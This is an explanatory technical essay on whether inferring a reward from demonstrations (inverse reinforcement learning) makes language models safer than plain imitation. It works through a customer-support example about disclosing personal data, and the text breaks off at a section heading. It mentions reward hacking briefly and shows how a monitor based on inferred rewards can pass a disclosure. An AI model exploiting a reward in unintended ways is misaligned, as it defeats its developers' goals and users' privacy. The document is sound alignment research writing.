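# Does inferring a reward from demonstrations make language models safer than imitating them?

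## Copying behaviour and inferring its purpose

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage but isn't consistently helpful or discreet. They then fine-tune it, often on demonstrations of good conduct. Each demonstration pairs a prompt with a response that the model should learn to give, and the person or model that wrote the response is the demonstrator.

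A developer can use demonstrations to train a language model in two ways. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, makes each token of the demonstrated responses more probable. Reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a scoring function under which the demonstrations are good choices, then trains the model to score well on it. If the score captures what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, the model might behave well in situations the examples don't cover, and might not repeat the demonstrator's mistakes.

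A company that wants a support assistant may have years of transcripts from its human agents. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) includes such dialogues among its examples of ready-made demonstrations. Occasionally someone asks for another customer's address or order history. Suppose the agents refuse in 95 of every 100 such conversations and disclose the data in the other 5, because they are tired or the person's story is convincing. The transcripts contain no indication that those 5 disclosures were mistakes.

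The problem of inferring a reward dates from Stuart Russell's 1998 paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for learning skills from experts and for finding out what natural systems optimize. Its use in AI safety came later. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans name Russell as the most notable proponent of using reward inference to teach machines human values. They find this approach promising but full of pitfalls, because nobody observes a person's values directly.

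Russell's own group identified two problems with the simplest version, in which a robot watches people, learns their reward function and acts on it. The first is that the robot might adopt the reward as its own, but a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee should not come to want coffee itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) fixes this by having the robot maximize the human's reward throughout. The second, harder problem is that the method assumes a demonstrator who acts optimally as if the robot did not exist, whereas someone who wanted to teach would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is. The paper proves that expert behaviour is not, in general, the best way to teach. Support transcripts have the same defect, because agents write them to close cases and rarely explain a refusal for a learner's benefit.

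Researchers had trained text generators with related methods by 2021, but reward inference entered the fine-tuning of large language models mainly through several papers in 2024. In March, Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast the standard method as a form of reward inference. In May, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, turned the idea into training algorithms, as did Sun and van der Schaar. In September, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared several variants with plain imitation on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

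### Text as a sequence of choices

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ for the response. At step $t$ the state consists of the prompt and the tokens so far, $(x, y_{<t})$, and the action is the next token, $y_t$. The new state is the old one with that token on the end, so the environment holds no surprises. The model is then a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole response is the product

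$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A chess program works within the same structure but also receives a result at the end of the game, which a support reply does not. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore describe text generation as a decision process whose reward function is missing.

Plain imitation does without the reward. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to solve

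$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. At each position the model receives the tokens that the demonstrator wrote up to that point, and training raises the log-probability of the one that the demonstrator wrote next. This amounts to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the demonstrator's responses and the model's. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the optimum is the demonstrator's own distribution. For the support company, that means an assistant that gives away customer data in 5 of every 100 such conversations.

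### From demonstrations to a reward

Reward inference starts by positing a reward $r_\phi(x, y)$, usually a neural network with parameters $\phi$, that gives each response a single number. A number alone predicts nothing about what people write, so the method also needs an assumption about how reward governs behaviour. The most common one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who used more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to work out what costs the drivers put on turns and on different types of road. For text, their maximum-entropy form reads

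$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp r_\phi(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp r_\phi(x, y')},$$

with the sum running over every possible response. Responses with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The name reflects how Ziebart and colleagues chose the formula: of all the distributions over routes that match the drivers' average use of each road feature, it is the one that adds no further preferences. It also leaves room for slips, because a worse choice keeps some probability.

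If the support replies are sorted into two kinds, refusing and disclosing, odds of 95 to 5 imply that refusing has the higher reward by $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change the odds, so only the difference between them matters. With real text, many quite different rewards fit the same transcripts.

The next step fits the reward by comparing the demonstrations with the model's own responses. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating gives

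$$\nabla_\phi \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y')\right].$$

An update along this gradient raises the score of the demonstration $y$ and lowers the scores of the responses $y'$ that a model following the current reward would write. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so Li and colleagues sample one response from the model for each demonstration and raise the demonstration's score relative to the sample's. Once the model's responses resemble the demonstrations, the increases and decreases cancel out.

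Training always treats the demonstration as the better of the pair. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that this is reasonable if the demonstrations are of high quality. When the agent gave away an address and the model declined to, the update raises the reward for giving it away. Refusal still ends up with the higher reward, but only because transcripts in which the agent gives away an address are rare.

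What remains is to optimize. The model generates responses, the reward grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The algorithm then goes back to refit the reward against the changed model, and alternates between the two. Training on the score alone would drive the model towards whatever text scores highest, including text that scores well by means nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual objective therefore includes a KL penalty:

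$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, often one trained by plain imitation, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy has the exact form $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r_\phi(x, y)/\beta)$, which is the maximum-entropy formula again, weighted by the reference model.

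The result depends heavily on $\beta$. If the reference model is neutral between refusing and disclosing, and $\beta$ is 1, the reward gap of 2.9 gives odds of 95 to 5 in favour of refusing, the same as plain imitation would have learned. Halving $\beta$ while keeping the reward fixed raises the odds to 361 to 1, so disclosures fall to about 0.3%. This is an improvement, but it comes from amplifying whatever most agents did. If they had disclosed in 95 conversations out of 100, the same change would have made disclosure almost certain.

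In a small example from Li and colleagues, the penalty has the opposite effect and stops the model from fully matching the demonstrations. The reference model gives each of three possible responses a probability of one third, and the demonstrations contain only the third response. Plain imitation moves all the probability to that response. Reward inference, with rewards confined between 0 and $R$, leaves each of the other two with probability $1/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$, or about 4.5% if $R/\beta$ is 3. (The paper prints a 2 in the numerator, which would make the probabilities sum to more than one.) Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a pre-trained model may know useful things that the demonstrations leave out. But it can help or harm safety. If the demonstrated response is a refusal and one of the others discloses an address, plain imitation would remove the disclosure, while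 reward inference would leave it some probability.

The reward can also come from a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability $D(x, y)$ that a response came from the demonstrations rather than the model. The simplest such reward is $r(x, y) = \log D(x, y)$, which is higher for responses that the classifier rates as more likely to be demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) use $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which for the best possible classifier equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability for the response divided by the model's.

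Suppose an early version of the assistant discloses data in 20 out of 100 conversations, and the classifier trains on equal numbers of replies from the agents and the assistant. A disclosure then has $D = 5/(5+20) = 0.2$ and a reward of about −1.6, while a refusal has $D = 95/(95+80) \approx 0.54$ and a reward of about −0.6. Training shifts the assistant towards refusing until its disclosure rate matches the agents'. At that point $D$ is one half for both kinds of reply, so both earn the same reward. This process, called distribution matching, trains the model until its responses are statistically indistinguishable from the demonstrations. Because the classifier then scores refusals and disclosures alike, it cannot serve afterwards as a measure of good conduct.

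### Whose text the model trains on

The optimizing step above is on-policy training, meaning the model learns from responses it has just generated. Off-policy training uses text from other sources. Plain imitation is off-policy because the model trains on the demonstrator's replies. It learns to continue partial replies written by the demonstrator, but once deployed it has to continue its own.

An assistant might begin a reply with the words "The address on that account is". Agents who refused seldom wrote that, so nearly all the transcripts that contain it go on to give an address, and plain imitation gives the model almost no examples of stopping there. On-policy training generates such openings and, if the reward is good enough, penalises the disclosure that follows. The 2025 survey by Sun and van der Schaar restates a classic result from 2011. In the worst case, an imitator's expected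 number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar states and so to more mistakes. If the learner is also given the right action for the states it reaches by itself, the growth is proportional to the number of steps. That guarantee requires a demonstrator who is available during training. Reward inference uses the inferred reward instead, which may be wrong in exactly those states.

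Inferring a reward does not require on-policy training, in which the model learns from text it generates itself. Wulfmeier and colleagues derive a version that uses only the demonstrations. It adds a term to the plain-imitation objective that ties the probability of each token to estimates of how much reward lies ahead before and after it. The term's weight is adjustable, and setting it to zero gives plain imitation. So if an experiment introduces both reward inference and on-policy training and the model becomes safer, either change could be the cause.

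### What would count as safer

For the support assistant, a safety advantage could show up in four places, each of which gives a test:

- The transcripts cover people who ask outright for somebody else's data. Suppose they contain nobody who claims to be the customer's doctor, and no software agent asking on a person's behalf. The assistant should protect the data in situations like these, which the demonstrations do not cover.
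- It should not copy errors, which here means disclosing less often than the agents' 5 in 100.
- It should be able to outperform the agents, for instance by seeing through a pretext that regularly fooled them, without doing new harm. An assistant that refuses customers their own records has bought its discretion too dearly.
- The method should not create a failure that plain imitation would not have had. If a classifier comes to recognize demonstrations by the agents' polite sign-off, the assistant could learn to hand over an address and sign off politely.

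Throughout, reward inference is compared with plain imitation on the same demonstrations. Outperforming the model as it was before fine-tuning is weak evidence that inferring a reward helps. So is outperforming plain imitation with the help of extra human ratings, because the ratings may explain the improvement. Ordinary benchmark scores also need careful interpretation. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured, among other things, accuracy on school mathematics problems and the quality of summaries, which are measures of performance and provide very little evidence about discretion. Sun and van der Schaar's 2024 experiments are more relevant because they use data on harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Even a result that directly concerns safety may settle only one of the tests. An assistant whose disclosures fall from 5% to 0.3% on familiar requests may still disclose the file to someone who claims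 to be a doctor.

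## Whether a goal is simpler than the behaviour it produces

The main reason to expect reward inference to generalize better than imitation predates language models. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still makes this argument, using the example of a robot learning from an expert driver. The robot could copy the driver's turns, or it could learn that the driver prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. That preference would still apply in another town, where the copied turns would be useless.

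Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The demonstrator's behaviour follows from a goal.
2. The goal has a shorter description than the behaviour.
3. Learners need fewer examples to find a short description, and a short description carries over better to new situations.
4. A developer should therefore infer the goal from the demonstrations and derive the behaviour from it.

For the support assistant, the goal might be to give personal data only to people with a right to it. The behaviour is a probability for every possible reply to every possible message, which seems like far more to learn than the goal.

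Behaviour doesn't always follow from a goal, at least if the goal has to be a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks can't be expressed as a reward function that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the company would accept an assistant that always checks identity by password, or one that always checks it by date of birth, but not one that uses passwords for some customers and dates of birth for others. A reward that scores each conversation separately can't express this, because if both consistent policies earn the top score, so does any mixture of them.

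### Fewer examples for simpler goals

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise link between short descriptions and few examples. It assumes that the true reward belongs to a known finite set $\mathcal{R}$. Specifying one member takes $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ bits, so a small set means a short description. If the demonstrator always answers correctly, the paper's learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's average reward after a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon$. This number does not depend on how many correct answers each question has.

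The learner starts by giving every candidate reward a weight of 1. For each prompt, it chooses the response that is correct under the largest total weight of candidates, then sees the demonstration. It discards every candidate under which the demonstration is wrong, and doubles the weight of every remaining candidate under which its own response is wrong. The total weight never rises, because the candidates under which the chosen response is correct weigh at least as much as those under which the demonstration is correct. Each time the learner's response is wrong under the true reward, that reward's weight doubles. After $M$ such mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal{R}|$, so with a million candidates the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

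Joshi and colleagues also construct a case in which plain imitation fails. In the support company example, suppose every transcript contains a refusal and there are two candidate rewards. The true reward accepts only refusals, while the other also accepts disclosures. A policy that refuses on every prompt in the transcripts and discloses on all others fits the data perfectly, so maximum likelihood may select it. The reward-based learner refuses on new prompts too, because both candidate rewards accept refusals.

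This is an argument for using rewards, but a language model is unlikely to fail in the way the example describes. The failing imitator chooses from a set of policies in which behaviour on one prompt has no bearing on behaviour on another, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one affects what it does on others. If the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known set, plain imitation has a guarantee of the same form. The reward-based learner is also impractical, since a direct implementation takes time and memory exponential in the number of the reward's parameters. It succeeds by doing well under all the candidate rewards at once, without inferring the true one, which Joshi and colleagues regard as impossible to recover from demonstrations alone in their setting.

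*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a related theorem about experts who solve the same task in different ways. Imitating them leaves a shortfall in reward that shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ demonstrations. The alternative is to learn a verifier that scores proposed actions, and its error shrinks as $1/n$. A hundred times more data reduces the imitator's shortfall tenfold at best and the verifier's error about a hundredfold. However, the verifier trains on recorded rewards, which support transcripts don't contain.

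### No new information

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, gives the strongest objection to inferring a goal first. Let $G$ be the demonstrator's goal, $\mathcal{D}$ the demonstrations and $\hat r$ a reward computed from them. Then

$$I(G; \hat r) \le I(G; \mathcal{D}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Computing a reward can lose information about the goal but can't add any. Nor can sampling responses from the model, because the reward that grades them came from the same demonstrations. If nobody in the transcripts claims to be a customer's doctor, no reward computed from them contains evidence of how the agents would have treated such a person.

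*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that there is no reason to train a reward first if rewards and policies are equally flexible. This is easy to check for demonstrations. Suppose each policy $\pi$ is given the reward $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. The maximum-entropy formula makes a response's probability proportional to $\exp r$, which here equals $\pi(y \mid x)$. The denominator is 1, so the formula returns $\pi$ itself. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood is therefore the same as imitating the demonstrations directly.

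Swamy and colleagues prove the corresponding result for preference pairs, in which a person has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better. Developers can train a policy directly on the pairs, for instance with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Alternatively, they can fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the policy against it. The two procedures produce the same policy if the possible rewards correspond exactly to the possible policies and both optimizations are perfect. The result still holds with a reference model and a KL penalty, provided that the set of policies contains the best one.

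The same reasoning applies to how Zeng and colleagues describe reward inference, which they credit with better generalization. They describe it as plain imitation's objective plus a constraint that the policy be optimal for some reward. If the reward can be any function, the constraint excludes almost no policies and so adds little to imitation. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, any policy $\pi$ that gives every response some probability is optimal for the reward $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

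Another of the theorems deals with demonstrations directly. Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, pairs each demonstration with a response that the model wrote to the same prompt, and trains the model to favour the demonstration. The model's own responses appear to supply something that plain imitation lacks, namely examples of what to avoid. Swamy and colleagues analyse a linear version with fresh samples from the current model. Its expected gradient, for a loss that training reduces, is

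$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\right].$$

The left-hand term is the gradient of plain imitation. The other term, which pushes down the model's own responses, is zero:

$$\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

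Probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so the slope of their sum is zero. If an assistant discloses with probability $p = 0.2$, the slope of the log-probability with respect to $p$ is $1/0.2 = 5$ for a sampled disclosure and $-1/0.8 = -1.25$ for a sampled refusal. Disclosures make up 20% of the samples and refusals 80%, so the average slope is $0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 1.25 = 0$. The model's own responses therefore add noise to individual updates but don't change the average update.

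The cancellation requires every pair to have the same weight. The original SPIN passes the difference between the two responses through a curved function, which gives some pairs more weight than others, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### What a simple reward could add

In practice, training through a reward model usually works better than training directly on preference pairs, so at least one of the theorems' assumptions must fail. Swamy and colleagues looked for the failing assumption by training Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using about 93,000 preference pairs. For offline training, they applied DPO to those pairs. For online training, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and applied DPO to the best and worst of each 25. Both methods used the same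 optimizer, optimizer settings and number of updates.

Online training won. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about that size when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through offline training, with no new human labels. They then tested several explanations:

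- The model's own responses might be more useful to train on than other text. Swamy and colleagues don't rule this out, but they can't identify a mechanism, since the labels come from a reward model with no new information.
- Offline training might do a worse job of keeping the policy close to the reference model. But both procedures used the same penalty.
- Extra samples might make the search easier even though they are redundant, much as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier when the given squares already determine the solution. Adding prompts until the online training set was nearly three times as large barely changed the win rate.
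- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. Swamy and colleagues replaced the human pairs with a narrow set, written by the initial model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online training from the initial model now only matched offline training, but an online round on top of offline training still helped.
- Reward models might generalize better to unfamiliar responses. They did, but they also ranked held-out pairs of the familiar kind better, which leaves the difference unexplained.

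Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, a learner can infer the reward by recognising that paths which reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than any others, but to learn the policy it must work out which way to turn at every cell. A learner that starts with a simple reward has to consider only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage procedure is equivalent to maximum likelihood over that smaller set, assuming that the policy can represent the reward's optimum exactly and that the best policy in the set corresponds to a simple reward. They know of no practical way to restrict the search to this set except by training the reward first.

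This is Ng and Russell's argument with a missing step added. Their version implicitly assumes that there are far fewer possible rewards than policies, but a modern reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a different final layer, so it can represent functions just as complicated. Swamy and colleagues answer that large networks trained by gradient descent still tend to find simple functions when simple ones fit. The data processing inequality still holds, but the learner's bias towards simple functions helps more when it applies to rewards than to policies.

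Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues also built two tasks in which they expected the advantage of online training to disappear. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, so producing an answer was hardly harder than judging it, and online training gained only about 1 point. In the other, they replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, a metric that rewards a summary for reproducing the words of a reference summary in order. A verifier for this metric has to store the reference for every post, and anyone with those references could get perfect scores by copying them. Online training didn't improve the model on this task. A second pass of offline training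 improved it slightly, so the model hadn't reached its limit.

These results are good evidence that the task matters, but both have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. A reward model without access to the reference summary will probably estimate ROUGE-L scores poorly, and a poor reward model would produce the same null result under almost any theory. The account also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data, yet the gap stayed roughly constant as the data grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that the available data fall far short of what would determine the policy, which is plausible but makes this prediction hard to test. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that comparisons with reinforcement learning can confuse the effect of optimizing a reward with the effect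 of training on more candidate responses, and online training here used 25 per post.

Later work also limits how far the result extends. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model under a 32-billion-parameter judge and under a 1.7-billion-parameter one, and concluded that the larger judge's greater capability matters for the gains. Small reward models may therefore be adequate for summaries but not for mathematics. The result may also depend on model size. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, the advantage of online over offline training fell from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion.

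Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of the explanation. They compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language model and preference pairs. An explicit one adds a scoring layer to the model's internal representation of the response. An implicit one uses $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reward that DPO trains. Swamy and colleagues had attributed the poorer rankings of implicit rewards to the need to learn to generate. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones while its language model remains almost unable to produce a correct answer. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with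 98.0% for the explicit one, even though the underlying model never generated a valid route.

"Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?" attributes the weaker generalization of implicit rewards to their reliance on specific wording. After training on responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement, explicit rewards ranked paraphrases of those responses perfectly, while implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of them correctly. But when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better. For the support assistant, an explicit reward might therefore recognize a disclosure in unfamiliar words, but there is less reason to expect it to outperform an implicit reward on an unfamiliar type of request.

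A simple reward is also useful only if training can find the behaviour it favours. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation and gave no credit for near misses. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it after a plateau of 40 steps, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. Partial credit let the model learn behaviour that it almost never produced at first. A score for the finished reply may therefore be easy to learn but still fail to teach the assistant a behaviour it never attempts, such as an identity check.

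In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues infer rewards only from preference pairs, not from demonstrations. They state that the argument extends to demonstrations, and cite the 2024 results of Sun and van der Schaar and of Wulfmeier and colleagues in support. The SPIN theorem shows that the mathematics does extend, but the data are different. A preference pair includes a response that someone judged worse, whereas inferring a reward from demonstrations requires assuming that the model's own reply is the worse one.

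### Whether good conduct has a short description

The premise most in doubt for safety is that the goal "behave well" is simpler than good behaviour itself. A rule to give data only to people with a right to it is short, but most of the difficulty is in deciding who has that right. It may include a parent, an executor, a police officer with a warrant, a doctor in an emergency, or a bookkeeper's software agent. If each case needs its own rule, the reward starts to resemble the ROUGE-L verifier, which is little more than a table of answers.

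People often collect demonstrations because they can't write the goal down. In their 2025 survey, Sun and van der Schaar list helpfulness and harmlessness among properties that are hard to quantify with a reward function. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that verifiers that are accurate, easy to run and resistant to exploitation exist only where formal rules settle the answer, as in proof checking, program execution and games. There may also be no single goal to find. If three raters rank replies A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no single score can reproduce the majority's preferences. Swamy and colleagues raise this problem for ratings from diverse groups of people.

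However, pre-training has already exposed the model to a lot of text about privacy and authority. A reward built on the model's internal representations doesn't have to define a "right" from scratch and may only need to refer to a concept the model already has. I find this plausible, but the policy starts from the same model, so it has the same advantage.

 

The length of the task may matter more. Choosing whether to refuse or disclose is nearly a one-step decision, like the two-word summaries, and the policy for such a decision can be read almost directly from the reward. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning. An agent that spends fifty steps settling a billing dispute across several databases could leak an address in many ways, and a rule that no address may reach an outsider is much shorter than a list of the safe sequences of actions.

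Swamy and colleagues' test with small reward models would work here too, though they ran it only on summaries of forum posts. If a reward model much smaller than the assistant could distinguish proper from improper disclosures as reliably as a large one, including for kinds of request absent from its training data, that would be evidence that discretion is simpler to judge than to practise.

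## Which reward the demonstrations pick out

A simple reward can still be the wrong one. The support agents could have refused in order to protect customers' privacy, avoid a reprimand or close the conversation quickly, and all three goals are simple. Identifiability is the extent to which the data single out one reward among all those that could explain them. More transcripts of the same kind may not improve it, because even someone who knew exactly how often the agents gave each possible reply to each prompt might be unable to tell these goals apart.

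The problem arises even if the learner has the right rationality model, meaning the right account of how people's choices depend on what they want. We assume for now that it does, because a wrong model adds errors of its own.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* called degeneracy a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a constant reward, such as zero for every reply, which makes every reply optimal, including the demonstrator's. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that further experiments on an optimal agent never rule this case out. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy from other policies by the widest margin. That gives a usable answer, but the preference for a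 wide margin comes from the designer, not the demonstrator.

Potential shaping produces a less obvious family of equivalent rewards. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add the change in potential to the reward at each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. In 1999, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proved that this change never alters which policies are optimal. Apart from rescaling the reward, it is the only change guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal without further assumptions about the environment.

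In text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Without discounting, the additions along a reply sum to the potential of the finished reply minus that of the prompt. If all finished replies have potential zero, the total reward of every reply to a given prompt changes by the same amount. The rewards for individual tokens can still look completely different. For example, the penalty for disclosing an address might fall on the words that introduce it or on the last digit of the postcode. A developer who inspects these rewards to see what the model has learned to avoid would partly be seeing the effects of an arbitrary choice of $\Phi$.

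Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterize the rewards compatible with a demonstrator's policy under three standard rationality models. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes but takes more valuable actions more often. A maximum-entropy demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness at each step. For the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) had already proved the Boltzmann case. An optimal demonstrator's policy reveals much less about the reward, because any reward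 that makes the same actions optimal in every state fits equally well.

Adding a token to a text has only one outcome, so S′-redistribution has no effect on anything that can happen within a reply. That leaves potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the maximum-entropy result as a formula. If $\lambda$ is the weight on randomness, the rewards compatible with a policy $\pi$ are

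$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. They also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. If a whole reply counts as one action, the formula reduces to

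$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \pi(y \mid x) + c(x),$$

with an arbitrary constant $c(x)$ for each prompt.

### One prompt and two replies

Consider a single prompt on which the demonstrator refuses with probability 0.8 and complies with probability 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the maximum-entropy model fixes the difference in reward:

$$r(\text{refuse}) - r(\text{comply}) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.386.$$

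Under the maximum-entropy model, rewards of 1.386 and 0 fit the demonstrations, as do 101.386 and 100, or the log-probabilities themselves, −0.223 and −1.609. A constant reward doesn't fit, because it would predict that the demonstrator refuses half the time. This model therefore rules out the extreme case of degeneracy. The optimality model doesn't rule it out, because an optimal demonstrator gives only best replies, so one who gives both replies must value them equally. Optimizing a reward that values them equally could produce an assistant that complies every time.

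| Assumption about the demonstrator | What the 0.8 and 0.2 determine | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives a best reply | Refusing and complying have equal reward | Their common level, and how much worse any other reply is |
| Maximum entropy, known weight | Refusing scores 1.386 more | A constant for the prompt |
| Maximum entropy, unknown weight | Refusing scores more | The constant and the size of the gap |

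Scores on different prompts can't be compared, because each prompt's rewards can be shifted by a different constant. Suppose the rewards for refusing and complying are 1.386 and 0 on the original prompt, and 6.386 and 5 on another prompt where the probabilities are the same. Both sets of rewards fit the data, but a monitor that flagged every reply scoring below 2 would flag the refusal on the original prompt and pass the disclosure on the other.

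The scale of the reward is also uncertain if we model the demonstrator's behaviour as the best policy under a KL penalty of unknown weight $\beta$. The gap between the rewards for refusing and complying is then $\beta$ times the difference between the demonstrator's log-odds of refusing and the reference model's. If the demonstrator refuses 80% of the time and the reference model refuses half the time, the gap is 0.139 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 13.86 when $\beta$ is 10. The sign of the gap depends on the reference model. If the reference model refuses 90% of the time, the gap is $\beta(\ln 4 - \ln 9) \approx -0.81\beta$, so complying has the higher inferred reward even though the demonstrator usually refused.

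Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of reward in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a scaled difference of log-probabilities plus a constant. They drop the scale and the constant on the grounds that neither affects the optimal policy. This is true of a policy that maximizes reward alone, but the scale matters under a KL penalty, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

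The demonstrations don't determine even the difference in reward between two replies to a prompt outside the data. Two rewards might match the demonstrator's log-probabilities equally well on every transcript, yet when a doctor asks, one might give refusing 10 points more than disclosing and the other might give disclosing 10 points more.

Without restrictions on the reward, the reward inferred on the training prompts consists of the log-probabilities that a perfect imitator would learn, plus arbitrary constants. On other prompts, it can take any value. So if reward inference does better than imitation on new prompts, the improvement must come from a restriction on the reward or from prior knowledge, such as what the model learned in pre-training.

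### Where the ambiguity is harmless

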